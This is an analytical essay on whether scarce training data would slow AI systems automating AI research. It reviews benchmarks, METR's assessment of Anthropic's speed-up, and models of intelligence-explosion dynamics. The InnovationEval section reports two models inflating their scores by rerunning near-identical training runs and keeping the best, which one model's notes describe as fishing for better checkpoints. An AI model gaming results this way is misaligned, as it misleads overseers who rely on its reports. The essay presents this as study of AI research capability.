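Automatic tests usually rely on small models, and a small trial can give the wrong answer about a large run. Suppose a new method makes training twice as efficient at 10^19 FLOP, but its advantage shrinks by 10% every time the computation grows tenfold. After seven such steps, at 10^26 FLOP, the advantage is

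2 × 0.9^7 = 0.96

and the new method is slightly worse than the old one. A second trial at 10^20 FLOP would show an advantage of 1.8, and ordinary variation between runs could easily hide the drop.

Small trials underestimate methods like the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale, and they may overestimate the benefit of carefully filtering training data if large models can learn from almost any text.

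Labs can reduce the risk by testing at several sizes and extending the trend, but larger trials use more computation. With a tenth of the final run's computation, a lab could run 1,000 trials at one ten-thousandth of full size, or ten at one-hundredth. A program can run either set, but if the lab has 1,000 ideas and chooses the larger trials, someone has to pick which ten to test.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

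Making that choice well takes research taste, and Reed doubts that AI companies have the data to teach it. Transformer's account of his view adds other skills that people learn on the job, such as coordinating dozens of research projects, running computing clusters the size of small cities, and making the chips inside them. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies nobody has done.

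Reed expects automated researchers to be especially weak at inventing new paradigms. He also sees a problem with using them to develop continual learning, because comparing how well two algorithms learn on the job requires a varied set of real jobs, which an isolated data centre doesn't have. Unseen video games could stand in for some of those jobs, but probably not for managing a company.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, sees a similar limit in daily work. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that a model which writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times more productive, because progress is still limited in areas where the model has worse judgement or can't check its own work well enough.

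Poor taste in choosing ideas does more harm when each trial takes more computing. Suppose one in 50 untested ideas works, and an experienced researcher can pick out a group in which one in ten works. If each trial takes 100 chip-hours, a system that picks at random uses an average of 5,000 chip-hours per success, and the researcher uses 1,000. A company with plenty of chips might accept that. But if each trial is a three-month run that uses all the company's chips, the system needs an average of more than 12 years per success, compared with two and a half for the researcher. Patel's comparison with mathematics therefore fits small experiments much better than decisions about the largest runs.

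### Recording the people who do the work

One proposed remedy is for AI companies to record their own researchers. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out that researchers do most routine jobs by typing, so a lab could collect their actions and train a model to imitate them. The lab could also train a model on each job separately, with a reward specific to that job. The goal is to shorten researchers' wait for results while people still choose the ideas. According to the essay, this would be easier than automating the whole process, because nobody yet knows how to train a model to have research taste.

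Recordings would supply far more examples of some tasks than of others. Suppose a company records 1,000 researchers for a year of 250 working days. If each fixes five bugs a day and chooses four projects a year, the company gets 1.25 million bug fixes but only 4,000 choices of project. It learns almost at once whether a fix worked, while many of the projects won't have a clear result by the end of the year.

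The recordings would at least include the ideas that researchers considered and dropped, which published papers leave out, but they wouldn't show whether those ideas would have worked. A lab could find out by running a sample of the rejected experiments, though that would take chips away from experiments it thought were better.

Work with AI agents leaves a more orderly record, because the instructions, code and results are already text. Patel cites an OpenAI report that the 10% of its researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. If a company saves records of these sessions, it can see what a researcher asked for, what the agent did and often whether the researcher kept the result.

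Raw screen recordings are harder to use. They have no clear task or score, so Peter McIntyre's doubts about quickly scaling up training environments apply to them too. If a researcher looked at a chart for ten minutes and then changed one number, the recording would show the change but not the reasoning behind it.

Reed imagines every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips used in AI, wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering an AI's questions. He suspects that an AI company would need months of this data just to begin, that its first attempt would fail, and that learning how to use the data would take longer still. He thinks delays like these could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years. Recording an AI lab should be easier than recording a chip factory, because much more of the work happens on a computer.

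### What AI researchers said

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Sixteen mentioned something that could limit progress towards automated AI research. Computing power came up in 11 interviews and data in five.

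Those who named data as a limit worried about having too little of it or about its quality. One company researcher saw no limit except possibly data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

These counts are a weak guide to opinion in the field. The interviewers invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and had one author classify the comments. The interviews also took place before the 2026 results in mathematics that changed Patel's mind.

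The number of interviewees who used the word "data" probably also understates how many shared the concern. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn whatever is most common in their data. By that reasoning, training a model on recordings of every researcher at a company would mostly teach it to have mediocre ideas.

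Others expected automating research to require much less taste. One professor imagined AI improving its own training by searching a huge number of possible settings, and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought the path to automation was clear, while academics more often thought automation would require new ideas. The company researchers have seen more of the unpublished progress, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies.

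One interviewee from a large technology company said it would be persuasive if models got better at judging research ideas in an area whose papers they had not trained on.

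## How well do AI systems do AI research now?

AI systems do best at AI research when someone else has chosen the problem and a program can score the answer. METR's RE-Bench has seven problems of this kind, such as speeding up low-level chip code. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, passed 62% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% three months later, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*. Researchers have since built harder tests.

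### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research taste, which is how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results once it has a problem to solve. The model describes each experiment to a programming agent instead of writing code itself. The agent runs the experiment on a single H100 chip, which the model can use for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour limit, and reports back. The agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in coding skill between the tested models should matter little.

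Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that nobody can train models on them, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. In it, the model being tested gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the average prediction error across the languages, so Zulu counts as much as Chinese, though the collection has only 12 million tokens of Zulu and 1.47 billion of Chinese. The model being tested has to decide which pages to keep and how many times to repeat the Zulu text.

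For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task, after being paid to read for 4 to 16 hours. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best expert attempt at each task was the standard.

The main measure is a "compute multiplier". If the expert uses 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and the model uses 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If their final scores differ, the comparison uses the lower one. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 across the tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

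The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. This is probably partly because a small lead in skill can produce a large multiplier when a model is near human level. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to their final score in 20 hours and spends another 20 hours on the rest. A model that is about 5% ahead of the expert at hour 20 has matched the expert's final score in half the time, so its multiplier is 2.

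The models also did worse without a reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, chance could explain these drops. The experts never tried the versions with hidden scoring, so their performance might have dropped just as much.

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

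The models didn't invent any new methods, either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. Most of the better ones combined existing methods, and a few modified a method, but none included a new component. The experts' submissions were similar, with 72% combining known methods, 20% tuning a known recipe and 8% modifying a known method. These tasks evidently reward good combinations, so they can't show whether people are better than models at inventing new methods.

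Models are also getting better at predicting how an experiment will turn out, which could save a lab from running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Their baseline was a naive forecast that each experiment scores the same as the last one, and random variation limits how accurate any forecast can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between that baseline and that limit. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

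### Improving a working system

RSI Bench covers more of the work of building a model. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers, in ten areas that include choosing training data, designing models and building evaluations. The agent starts with a working system and has up to 12 H100-hours to improve it. It can check its progress any number of times, but a hidden test determines its final score.

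The score is the share of the gap between the starting system and a perfect result that the agent closes:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (perfect result − starting result)

On one task, the starting system solves 11% of problems. An agent that raises this to 74% scores 71%, because it gained 63 of the 89 percentage points that remained. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score of the 13 models across all 45 tasks, at 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks.

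凤凰网科技's *AI模型要实现自我改进？* (2026) wrongly describes the top result as a 29.7% improvement in performance. The agent in the example above solved almost seven times as many problems, but its score was 71%.

It is hard to tell whether 29.7% is good, because a perfect result may be impossible. Yi and Gosai give 100% accuracy and zero loss as examples of a perfect result. Zero loss is out of reach because text is never fully predictable. Suppose a starting model has a loss of 3.5, and the best researchers in the world could get it down to 3.3 in the time allowed. They would score

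(3.5 − 3.3) / 3.5 = 5.7%

If the pretraining tasks are scored this way, 6.2% could be an excellent result, or a poor one if experts would reach 20%. The announcement gives no human scores, so we can't tell which.

The choice of tasks also keeps scores down. Two reviewers at Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, check that each task is still hard for leading models before accepting it. This makes the benchmark useful for tracking progress, but its average score understates how well models do on AI research tasks in general.

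The agents' behavior is easier to interpret than their scores. Yi and Gosai report that the agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts. Yi told *WIRED*, in remarks that 凤凰网科技 repeats, that human researchers keep going out of stubbornness, obsession or a wish for better results. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a month earlier.

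### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can come up with a new method, which none of the models in TasteVal did. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from January 2026 that two of the tested models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO to make use of the error messages and other written feedback that ordinary reinforcement learning discards. It works as follows:

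1. The model attempts a problem, and the environment returns written feedback.
2. The same model goes over its attempt again with the feedback in its input, and gives a new probability for each token.
3. Training moves the model's original probabilities, without the feedback, towards the new ones.

Suppose a program crashes because a loop runs one step too far. GRPO would discourage every token in the program equally. With SDPO, the model would read the error message and mainly lower the probability of the tokens that set the loop's limit, so training concentrates on the mistake. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can also learn from a problem the model has never solved.

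Epoch AI asked Sol and Fable 5 to invent a method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one chip for four months, and no internet access. Owen compares their improvement with SDPO's. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar training time and excluded improvements the rules didn't allow. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method didn't help.

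Both models then inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average without any real improvement. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would have to check all of a model's results for such tricks, which would use up some of the time that automation saves.

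Newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data also fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still didn't match the paper's results. In this case, reading about a new technique was not enough to reproduce its benefits.

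This comparison covers only one innovation, and it sets a high bar because Epoch AI picked a paper that had succeeded. Many people who try to invent a training method fail and never publish. A capable researcher with the same chips might also have achieved less than 15% of SDPO's gain. To find out how models compare with typical researchers, Epoch AI would need to test people under the same conditions and repeat the comparison with other innovations.

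### Open-ended projects

In all of these tests, someone had already decided what to measure. FrontierML, a set of 25 machine-learning research tasks, leaves more of that decision to the agent, which gets 12 hours to design its own experiments and measures. All five models tested fell short of the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

The CRUX study, by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and colleagues, asked an AI system to write complete research papers. AI-written papers have occasionally done well in peer review. For example, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers to a conference, and one scored highly enough for acceptance. Kapoor considers peer review unreliable, so the study had its papers judged by people with more reason than peer reviewers to read them closely.

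虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of an article from *Nature*'s publisher, reports that Kapoor's team gave an AI system only the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The system, built around Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credits for each. The original authors then scored the system's two papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

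The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote a plausible review of earlier work and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, and when its method failed, it kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little instead of going back. It also reviewed its own work too leniently and left a lot of its time and computing power unused.

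Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to someone else's. Some experts also blamed the software around the model for giving it too little structure, and Kapoor's team is still improving that software. But none of this explains why a system submitted a conclusion that meant so little when it still had days left to work.

Models also do poorly at judging or proposing ideas without testing them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. The 77% figure is also higher than it would be for typical proposals,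 because the benchmark kept only judgments that researchers felt strongly about.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same four fields later published. The agents often found the directions a field was working on, but were worse at choosing the concrete approaches that people pursued. The comparison measures agreement with human researchers, so a proposal that nobody else pursued might still have been the best one.

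### Progress inside the companies

Public tests don't show what AI companies can do with their unreleased models, large computing budgets and internal data. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside look at this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models.

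METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

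METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is more uncertain. On a simple reading, other causes would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.2, and AI raised it from there to about 2. Lorica notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration. METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis might have shown whether data was one of them. According to METR, Anthropic made the redactions to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

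The redactions matter because Anthropic's public and private accounts have differed before. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2, although it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

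Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Even if METR's estimate is right, this evidence shows that Anthropic's successive models are improving faster on such tasks, but not that they have become good at choosing research questions. The company's human researchers may still be choosing most of those.

Other company figures measure how much work AI does, but they are easy to over-interpret because people may still request, correct and approve the code that AI writes. Salvaggio cites Anthropic's claim in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. According to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of code changes there involve very little human interaction.

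The METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that producing more code doesn't speed up research by the same factor. When code takes less effort to write, people also use it to test ideas they wouldn't have bothered with before, and many of those ideas are less valuable.

By Anthropic's count, Claude "led" more than 26% of research in August, but that can't account for METR's twofold figure by itself either. If that work had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To reach twofold, AI would also have to be speeding up much of the work that people still led. Staff surveys could help show whether it is, but METR (2026), in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, found the company's survey of model use weak evidence. The sample was small, and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

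Anthropic has also reported a research project that Claude agents carried out from start to finish. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model on a weaker model's imperfect answers so that it performed as well as if it had been trained on better ones. They closed 97% of the performance gap in a total of 800 hours of work, while people had closed 23% in a week, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI* (2026). The comparison favours the agents, because 800 hours is 20 working weeks for one person. But the result is impressive, and it fits the pattern from the public tests, because the size of the gap gave the agents a clear score to improve.

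### Is a shortage of data the reason?

A shortage of examples could explain why models do worse as the work becomes more open-ended. So could unclear goals, long projects or too little computing power. The tests differ in several of these ways at once:

| Test | What the agent aims for | Computing per attempt | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A visible score | 40 chip-hours | Best expert attempt | 2.3 times as efficient |
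| RSI Bench | A visible practice score | Up to 12 chip-hours | Perfect result | 29.7% of the gap |
| InnovationEval | A known score, using a new method | 3,000 chip-hours | One published method | 15% of its gain |
| CRUX | A good paper | $3,000 of credits | Original authors' marks | 2 out of 6 |

InnovationEval gives the best evidence that a shortage of examples limits AI systems. The agents had a clear goal and plenty of computing power but failed to invent a good method, and there are few records of people inventing such methods. The models that knew about SDPO had seen perhaps one paper on it, which may not have been enough to learn to use it well. But Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after a few bad experiments, so a lack of persistence could explain its failure equally well.

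TasteVal is evidence against the simplest version of the theory. Detailed records of experts designing experiments are scarce too, at least in public, but Opus 5.5 still did better than the experts. A shortage of examples seems to matter much less when the agent gets a quick, reliable score.

Unclear goals would explain the CRUX results well, since the system got no signal that its conclusions had become worthless, but they don't explain the InnovationEval results, because those agents had a clear goal. Length alone is also a weak explanation. TasteVal's runs could last five days and CRUX's lasted up to six, yet their results were very different. But TasteVal's agents got a score after almost every experiment, which effectively broke a long project into short ones.

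Too little computing power is most plausible as an explanation for failures on RSI Bench's pretraining tasks, where half a day on one chip allows only very small training runs. It is a poor explanation for the other failures, because CRUX's system didn't use all its credits and InnovationEval allowed 250 times as many chip-hours as RSI Bench. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested agents on whole projects from idea to finished paper, also concluded that computing power was not the bottleneck. OpenRSI, a project involving several universities, plans tasks that allow between about 5,800 and 20,900 H100-hours per run. If agents still made little progress on pretraining with that much computing power, small budgets would no longer be a good explanation.

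These explanations also overlap. Labs have few training examples of open-ended research partly because it is slow and hard to score, so a model that fails at it may lack practice for exactly those reasons. To separate the causes, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change one thing at a time:

| Change | What a large improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Train the model on many records of similar research | It lacked examples |
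| Tell the agent exactly how its work will be scored | The goal was unclear |
| Have someone check the work each day and restart it if it has gone wrong | The project was too long for it |
| Supply ten times as many chips | It lacked computing power |

The training comparison needs two copies of one model. One would train on records of research projects, including failed experiments and the reasons for dropping them, and the other would train for just as long on unrelated material. Both would then work on new projects in the same field, with the same goal, time and chips. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on InnovationEval can't replace this, because Astra had probably seen the SDPO paper and was also more capable in general, so either could explain a difference in their scores.

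Human researchers should also try each version of the task. If hiding the score worsens their results as much as it worsens the models' results, the task is harder for anyone without a score, and the models have no special weakness.

Such a study would have to be much larger than the current ones. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell to 49% of its original value, but the 95% interval ran from 19% to 104%. With 16 equally varied tasks, the interval would narrow to roughly 32% to 75%, enough to show that the drop was real. The chips for such a study are affordable, but the research records are harder to get, and AI companies hold most of them.

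## How much would scarce data slow an acceleration under way?

Once AI systems can do AI research without people, progress speeds up only if the extra labour from better software outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Most models of a software intelligence explosion express that balance as a single number, r.

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far, so doubling it means doing as much again. If r is 2, doing as much research again makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, it makes the software only about 1.4 times as efficient.

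The value of r determines how long each doubling of efficiency takes compared with the last:

1. To double efficiency, researchers must multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). If r is 1.5, that is 1.59.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 1.59 times as much new research as the one before.
3. The software is now twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
4. The next doubling takes 1.59 / 2 = 0.79 times as long.

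In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so the doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 4.8 months and the tenth about three weeks. All ten take about 26 months and make the software roughly 1,000 times as efficient. The formula then implies infinitely many doublings in the next three months, so it must fail at some point. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such runaway growth requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. The formula is still useful for comparing delays over the first few doublings.

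### How good are the estimates of r?

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI by comparing the growth in software efficiency with the growth in published papers, which they used as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a separate estimate, based mainly on how quickly the cost of running models has fallen, and lists an older one from computer chess.

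| Basis of the estimate | Central r | Range | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 72% as long as the last |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 87% |
| Reinforcement learning (Ho and Whitfill) | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 | 89% |
| Efficiency of AI systems (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 96% |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 115% |

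Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Counting papers is also a poor measure of research effort because it misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a transformer component inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that efficiency rose at a constant rate.

A second method uses figures from OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency rose about threefold. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96.

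*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the three estimates based on papers to calculate how quickly progress might speed up. Each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, and AI progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. But the paper's averages imply that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill consider that kind of result unrealistic. If twice as many researchers made progress exactly twice as fast, the same r of about 1.4 would mean that each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and that progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months.

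The biggest uncertainty is the effect of the fixed supply of chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's simple adjustment for this cut every estimate of r by about two-thirds, to below 1. Progress would then slow down however much data the company had. The calculations below assume that r is above 1, because otherwise there would be no acceleration for a data shortage to slow.

### The paradigm tax

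Davidson expects a limited quantity of data to matter least once AI systems are doing the research. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion don't depend on having more and more data. Researchers can use the same data in every experiment, and a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't train on vastly more data.

Coverage is a bigger problem, because of the paradigm tax on techniques that people haven't written about. Davidson's analysis for Forethought describes how the tax would arise:

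1. AI systems match human researchers overall despite learning less from each example, partly because they have trained on millions of human-written explanations of current methods, billions of lines of code, and RL environments that people built over several years.
2. The AI systems invent new techniques, some perhaps as important as the transformer. They may also invent new programming languages and new ways of organising research.
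3. The old explanations, code and environments become less relevant. The next AI systems understand the new techniques less well than they understand the old ones, and may fall back below human level at research.
4. The company can generate a large and varied set of examples of each new technique, or improve how its models learn. Both take researchers and chips away from other work.

A company could avoid this problem by sticking to familiar techniques, but it would then miss some of the best ideas, which would also slow progress.

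Davidson gives two accounts of how long the tax lasts. In one, each new paradigm arrives without a body of writing about it, so the company faces a similar tax each time. In the other, the company eventually develops learning methods that let AI master a technique from very few examples, and the tax disappears.

A temporary data shortage could still cause a long delay, because the early doublings take the longest. In the example with r at 1.5, the first three of the ten doublings take 14.5 of the 26 months. If the shortage made those three take twice as long and then ended, all ten would take about 41 months.

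The second delay comes from the human-quality ceiling, beyond which AI systems have to make better data themselves. Davidson treats this too as a slowdown at every step. Forethought imagines an explosion that would take four months to reach somewhat superhuman AI and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each stage takes 50% longer, those times become six months and a month and a half, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

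Davidson thinks the two problems together probably wouldn't more than double the length of the explosion. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much either problem slows research in a lab where AI does the research.

### What if the handicap grows?

Davidson's conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same size. The table uses the earlier example, in which r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

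| Effect of scarce data | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 months | 3 weeks |
| Every doubling takes 1.5 times as long | 39 months | 5 weeks |
| Handicap grows by 10% per doubling | 35 months | 8 weeks |
| Handicap grows by 26% per doubling | 60 months | 6 months |
| Handicap grows by 40% per doubling | 101 months | 15 months |

In the last three rows, the first doubling has no handicap. A handicap that grows by 26% with each doubling cancels the acceleration, because 0.79 × 1.26 ≈ 1. If it grows faster, each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth of about 22% per doubling would already use up all of Davidson's factor of two.

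The margin is much smaller if r is closer to 1. At an r of 1.2, the acceleration ends if the handicap grows by more than 12% per doubling. That limit is 5% at Tadepalli's 1.07 and about 39% at 1.9.

Davidson argues that the handicap is constant by comparing two successive improvements, both beyond the human-quality ceiling. The lack of better human data makes both improvements harder, but it gives no reason to expect the second to be hindered more than the first.

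This argument is sound, but it assumes that AI systems can keep improving their own data without steeper diminishing returns than before. The estimates of r come from years when companies could filter the web and hire better experts. Judging by the yearly gains in Patel and Han's experiment, data accounts for roughly two-thirds of the progress. If r is 1.5, about 1.0 of that would come from better data and 0.5 from everything else. If each doubling of effort above the ceiling improved data only half as much as it used to, r would fall to 1.0, which has the same effect as a handicap that grows by 26% per doubling.

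Ho and Whitfill also think an explosion would be less likely if most software progress turned out to come from better data. But they add that AI systems might improve data themselves, by checking answers, writing more varied problems and helping to build RL environments.

### Evidence for a constant or growing handicap

If progress got much harder as data neared the human-quality ceiling, we should already see signs of it. AI companies have moved from cheap crowdsourced examples to work by highly qualified experts, so their data is already close to the ceiling in many areas. Davidson notes that if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but the evidence came mostly from tasks with clear scores, where scarce data matters least. Companies have also added chips and staff, so progress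 could hold steady even if data limits were making it harder.

The value of r could even rise. If data gets steadily harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, the historical trend already includes some of that slowdown. Past the ceiling, the difficulty would stop increasing, and progress would accelerate more than the historical trend suggests. Davidson considers this possibility but thinks the difference between collecting good data from people and constructing better data from scratch is sharper than this implies.

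Self-play models plateaued early, which is some evidence that scarce data would slow an acceleration more as it went on. But those models repeated one fixed method, while AI researchers could change their method when it stopped working.

The paradigm tax could also build up over several generations. Suppose the first new technique modifies the transformer, and the fifth builds on the four before it, all invented by AI. To understand the fifth, a model needs to understand the other four, and people have written almost nothing about any of them. If the lab has produced good teaching material for the first four, the fifth may be no harder to learn than they were. If it hasn't, the shortage of material gets worse with each generation.

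Research taste is a particular worry, because it can go out of date. One reader of the Forethought essay thought a real intelligence explosion might be difficult or impossible until AI learns roughly as efficiently as people do, because researchers have to keep acquiring taste as the field moves. Davidson replies to a similar concern that nobody can have ten years' experience with a brand-new technique, and that AI systems can eventually learn a new one faster than people. They can read everything about it, and thousands of copies can practise with it at once. If it takes 1,000 experiments to move the field forward one step, a human researcher may have worked on ten of them, while an AI system could train on the records of all 1,000.

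That advantage is largest when experiments are small and plentiful. If a step depends on three large training runs, AI systems have only three results to learn from, no matter how many copies of the systems are running.

A lab could measure whether the handicap is growing by recording how much data and computation its models need to become as good at using each major new technique as they are at using an established one. If three successive techniques each need 1.5 times as much as the established one did, the handicap is constant. If they need 1.5, 2 and 2.7 times as much, it is growing by about a third each time, which would end the acceleration at an r of 1.5. No company has published such figures.

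### Work that cannot be sped up

Another way to model a shortage is to assume that some of the work can't go any faster. If that work takes up a tenth of the time, and AI makes everything else s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

Research goes 5.3 times as fast when s is 10 and 9.2 times as fast when s is 100. It can never go more than ten times as fast, however large s is.

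The fixed tenth might be time spent waiting for data that can't be gathered any faster, such as reports from people using a new model. In the example with r at 1.5, a tenth of the first six-month doubling is 0.6 months. If every doubling includes that wait, the ten doublings together take about 30 months instead of 26. The wait makes little difference at first, but no doubling can take less than 0.6 months.

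Tadepalli's model treats this limit as one case in a more general model. It assumes that people still have to do some research tasks, and asks how far extra work on other tasks can make up for that. If it can't make up for it at all, and people are needed for a tenth of the tasks, research can go at most ten times as fast as it would with people alone. The whole human staff concentrates on that tenth, so they get through it ten times as fast. In general, the limit is

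(share of tasks that need people)^(−1/(1 − σ))

σ measures how easily work on one task can substitute for work on another. At σ = 0 the limit is ten. At Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, it is about 370, so even a modest amount of substitution makes a huge difference.

The limit also rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks. Tadepalli therefore finds that an explosion requires AI systems both to become more efficient at the tasks they can already do and to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Efficiency gains alone would leave people as the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, while taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient would spread a fixed number of chips across more and more work.

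Each condition has its own r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli's best estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for taking over tasks. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both were above 1 in 49% of cases, and only the r for efficiency failed to exceed 1 in another 37%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the data is too poor to support one.

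On these figures, hard-to-automate tasks look like a smaller obstacle than slow gains in efficiency. But the figure of 3.45 relies on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. This assumption fails where data is scarce. A senior researcher might take an hour to choose between two experiments, and a model with a week-long horizon might still choose badly because it has seen few examples of good choices.

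The estimate also depends on how quickly horizons grow in real research. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 131 days. If the true figure were more than about 450 days, this condition would fail as well. Naam reports that the horizon for work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. Five months is a short period, but this internal work is closer than benchmark tasks are to the research Tadepalli models.

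### Methods that only pay off at larger scale

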